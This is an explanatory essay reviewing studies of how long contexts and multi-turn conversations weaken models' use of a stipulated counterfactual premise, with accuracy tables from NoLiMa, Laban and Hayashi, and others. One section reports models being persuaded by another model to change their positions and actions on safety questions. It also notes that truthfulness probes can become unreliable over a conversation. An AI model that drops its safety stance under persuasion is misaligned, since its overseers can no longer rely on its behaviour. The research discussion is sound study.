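*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses texts that would suit the distance part of this test. They run from 10,000 to one million characters and contain a sentence about a character and, in one version, a second sentence that contradicts world knowledge. The model has to cite the sentences that support its answer. If the premise were about Paris, these citations could help distinguish a model that missed the premise from one that found it but answered from memory.

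### Finding a fact when the question shares no words with it

*NoLiMa* (2025) tests ordinary facts, but it comes close to separating the two losses. The researchers hid a sentence about a character in a long text made of book snippets, then asked which character fitted a description. If the hidden sentence says that Mara lives beside the Eiffel Tower, a direct question asks who lives beside the Eiffel Tower, a one-hop question asks who has been to Paris, and a two-hop question asks who has been to France. The last two questions share no words with the hidden sentence, and the model has to know where the tower is to answer them.

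Each length had 7,540 tests, which combined 58 pairs of questions and sentences, five texts and 26 positions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B. A dash means the paper gives no score for that kind of question at that length.

| Question | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One-hop | 90.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| Two-hop | 70.7% | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
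| Two-hop, step by step | 82.4% | 70.1% | 56.7% | 34.3% |
| Two-hop, with four names to choose from | – | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

At 32,000 tokens, the model almost always found the hidden sentence when the question repeated its words, but it made the two-hop connection only about a quarter of the time. Giving the model four names to choose from helped a great deal, partly because one of them matched a word in the hidden sentence, though guessing among four names would already give 25%. Step-by-step reasoning helped less. The researchers point out that the question contains only one clue, so there is little for the model to break down.

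The question about the Louvre is similarly difficult because it doesn't contain the word "Paris". But Mara is invented, so a model that misses the sentence about her has no remembered answer to give, whereas a model that misses the premise about Paris can confidently answer "France". Competition from remembered facts could therefore make a counterfactual premise fade faster than these scores suggest.

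In the main test, 11 of the 13 models scored no more than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. GPT-4o kept more than half of its short-text score at 128,000 tokens. Reasoning models also scored lower on longer texts when tested on the ten hardest pairs, with OpenAI's o1 falling from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

Some later models still have this problem. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a company that makes search databases for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. They became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on *NoLiMa* fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On another question-answering task,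 Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Both are small models, so their scores can't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### Position and dilution

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input. This suggests that models would use a premise better if it appeared in the opening message than if it were introduced halfway through a long conversation.

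The effect still appeared in Llama 3.3 70B on one-hop questions at 32,000 tokens. On two-hop questions, longer texts lowered accuracy at every position, including the start and end. To separate position from length, *NoLiMa* placed the hidden sentence in the last 2,000 tokens of texts of different lengths. Accuracy on two-hop questions changed little with its position in that stretch but fell as the whole text grew longer. The Llama models encode how far apart two tokens are, and the hidden sentence was equally far from the end in the short and long texts. *NoLiMa* therefore attributes the drop to the amount of text that attention has to cover.

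A simplified calculation shows how this dilution could work. Attention gives every token in the context a share, and the shares add up to 1. If a relevant token has score s and each of N other tokens has score 0, the relevant token's share is

e^s / (e^s + N)

Suppose that e^s is 1,000 when the question and the premise are related only in meaning. The premise then gets 50% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens but only 3% among 32,000. If a matching word raises e^s to one million, the premise gets 97% even among 32,000. This calculation leaves out the many heads and layers of real networks, but it fits the difference between direct and two-hop questions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that length can hurt performance even when a model retrieves the right information.

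Position may still play some part. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* introduces a method that adjusts a model's position signals according to the question. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%, but that is still only about half of the 56.5% the adjusted model scored at 4,000 tokens.

### Attention to the opening instructions

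Tests on long documents can't show whether the number of turns matters separately from length. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test each round, the researchers took the conversation up to that point, replaced the last message with a test question and had a program score the answer. The test questions therefore never became part of the conversation.

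In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, each copy on average gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could infer only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions more consistently, but its score still dropped by 10%. The 100 system prompts covered five categories. The closest to a stipulated premise was remembering certain facts, but the reported scores are averages over all five categories.

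Li and colleagues then measured the share of attention, π, that went to the system prompt. It stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas attention spread evenly over the conversation would make π shrink steadily with every new token. They call this attention decay, and suggest that another speaker's words change the context more than the model's own continuation does. If so, 40 short exchanges could weaken a premise more than a single reply of the same total length.

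The link between attention and behaviour is less certain. The main plot of attention decay shows a single head in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while the main test of behaviour used the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers acknowledge that they had only shown the two effects occurring together. They therefore tried a method called split-softmax, which replaces π with

π^k, where k is between 0 and 1

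and scales down attention to everything else to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. This improved instruction-following, as one would expect if lost attention causes the drift. But extra attention to an instruction might improve obedience whatever had caused the model to drift.

### Later text that competes with the premise

A conversation about Paris will probably mention France eventually, which could weaken a premise that places Paris elsewhere. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, models tended to favor the passage that agreed with their memory when passages conflicted. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's, one ordinary sentence could undo a redefinition. However, both studies used short prompts.

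Later text may interfere without stating the real fact. *NoLiMa* added an irrelevant sentence containing the key word from the question, which reduced the maximum length at which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. *UNREAL* (2026) similarly reports that passages selected by a search system lowered scores on the benchmark more than the same number of random passages. A guide to Parisian restaurants would therefore probably weaken the premise more than a bread recipe of the same length, even if the guide never named the country.

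The model's own replies can also contradict the premise. If it once calls the Louvre "France's largest museum", the real country stays in the context, in the model's own words. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that this could affect later answers, since all five of his models accepted a false sentence less often when the conversation already contained their own answer. A tester could measure the effect by inserting either a lapse or a statement consistent with the premise into otherwise identical conversations and comparing the later answers.

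### Getting lost in a conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), the best-known study of mistakes that persist across turns, concerns tasks rather than premises. It split each of 600 instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, school mathematics and summarising documents. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and in later turns says how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

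Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when models received an instruction in parts than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's mathematics score, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. A model's best attempts at a task got only somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

Laban and Hayashi attribute much of this to premature answers. In programming and mathematics, models averaged 30.9% in conversations where they first proposed a full solution in the first fifth, compared with 64.4% where they waited until the last fifth. Early solutions contain guesses about missing details, and the models often failed to drop these guesses when the details arrived. The researchers didn't control when a model answered, so differences between problems could explain part of the gap. But final answers in multi-turn conversations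 were 20–300% longer than single-turn ones, which fits with old guesses accumulating.

These losses are little evidence about the effect of distance, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the same problem when the instruction came in only two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference. A premise such as "Paris is in Italy" is also complete from the start, so the model doesn't have to guess the missing parts. Neither model did noticeably worse on a translation task where each turn added new sentences that could be translated separately. A series of separate questions about French monuments resembles that task. Developing an alternate history over many messages is more like the tasks where models did worse, because each new detail can require changes to what the model has already written.

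Two results from the summarising task are more relevant to fading premises. The models often exceeded their 300-word limit in multi-turn conversations. They also neglected the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, while 8% were to documents from turns two and three. This effect was generally weaker in the stronger models.

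### When accumulated text changes a model's position

A long context can also change a model's views. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics before and after giving them something to discuss or read, and counted how often their answers changed. They separately tested behaviour by recording which action or software tool a model chose, since the choice could imply a position.

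| Activity | Model | Changed its stated position | Changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with another model | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Debate with another model | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion by another model, using information | GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Reading about politics | GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Reading about politics | Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing over ten rounds. The effect of reading conservative books generally grew between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens. With progressive books, any change usually came early.

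The discussion results may overstate how easily models change position in general, because the researchers chose safety questions on which one model complied and another refused. Opinions also differ from geographical facts, for which the model has a firmly stored answer. Still, under persuasion, GPT-5's stated position changed much more often than its behaviour, so it didn't always act on a claim it had accepted. This resembles a model that can state a premise but not apply it.

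These results also suggest that a premise need not fade as the context grows, since later text can either weaken or strengthen it. Fifty messages about real French politics would probably weaken the premise that Paris is in Italy, but fifty pages of a novel in which the city's ministries fly Italian flags might strengthen it.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found a similar change inside the network by examining directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to concepts such as factuality. Information that the model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes affected information relevant to the conversation, while generic information mostly stayed the same. A premise about Paris requires similar selectivity, because it should change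 related facts and leave unrelated ones as they were. But a change in how the network represents a claim doesn't establish that the model's answers about the claim's consequences change too.

The study also found that shifting the model's activations along one of these directions could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A probe that separates true from false statements in a short prompt may therefore be unreliable 50 messages later, which makes it harder to use the model's activations to track how a stipulated fact fades.

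Drift may also reach a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied rewriting tasks and simulated conversations from a benchmark called τ-bench, and found that models' departures from their goals levelled off instead of growing indefinitely. A simple equation shows how this can happen. If a model keeps a fraction a of its existing drift x at each turn and adds an amount b, then

new x = ax + b

and x settles at b / (1 − a). With a = 0.8 and b = 2, the drift settles at 10, and halving b would halve that level.

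Drift that levels off is reassuring only if it levels off at a low level. A model could settle at answering "Italy" 90% of the time, having largely kept the premise, or 10% of the time, having almost lost it. The study measured goals and tasks, so it doesn't show where answers about a counterfactual premise would settle.

### Reminders, lists and summaries

The obvious remedy is to repeat the premise. Laban and Hayashi tested two kinds of repetition on four of their tasks.

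| Form of the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| In pieces over several turns | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| In pieces, with each turn repeating all earlier ones | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| In pieces, with everything restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Restating everything at the end recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repetition at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Both methods gave the model the whole instruction by the final message, so missing information can't explain the remaining loss. The earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, was probably still hurting its performance.

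Li and colleagues also tried repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. For the same drop in score on a general-knowledge test, repeating the prompt worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation and worse near the beginning. They also tested classifier-free guidance, which uses the same formula as context-aware decoding except for how the strength setting is written. It kept the model to its instructions very well in the first round but not in longer conversations. In *Drift No More?*, reminders of the goal lowered the level at which drift settled.

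Reminding a model of a premise may not be enough if the model has trouble applying it. Llama 3.3 70B did worse on two-hop questions in longer texts even when the relevant sentence was within 2,000 tokens of the question. This suggests that a user who repeats "Paris is in Italy" just before asking about the Louvre might still get a worse answer in a long conversation than in a new one.

A written list of facts about the imagined world could help more if it included consequences as well as the premise. With "The Louvre is in Italy" on the list, a question about the Louvre becomes a direct question, which Llama 3.3 70B could still answer at 32,000 tokens. But the model would then be copying a consequence someone else had worked out, and nobody can list every consequence in advance. A long list can also cause trouble, as Feng and colleagues found when they gave small Qwen models hundreds of facts.

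Laban and Hayashi provide indirect support for short lists. When they put all the pieces of an instruction in one message as bullet points, models scored 95.1% of what they scored with the original wording. That figure is somewhat inflated because they had discarded instructions that worked much less well as bullet points in preliminary tests. They advise users whose conversations go wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result.

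This removes the old mistakes, but the premise is then kept only if the summary includes it. The same risk arises when software replaces the early messages of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary includes only the fact that the user is writing a novel about a theft at the Louvre, a model reading it has no information that would place the museum outside France. Changes to attention or decoding cannot recover a premise that is no longer in the context, so users should check that the summary includes it.
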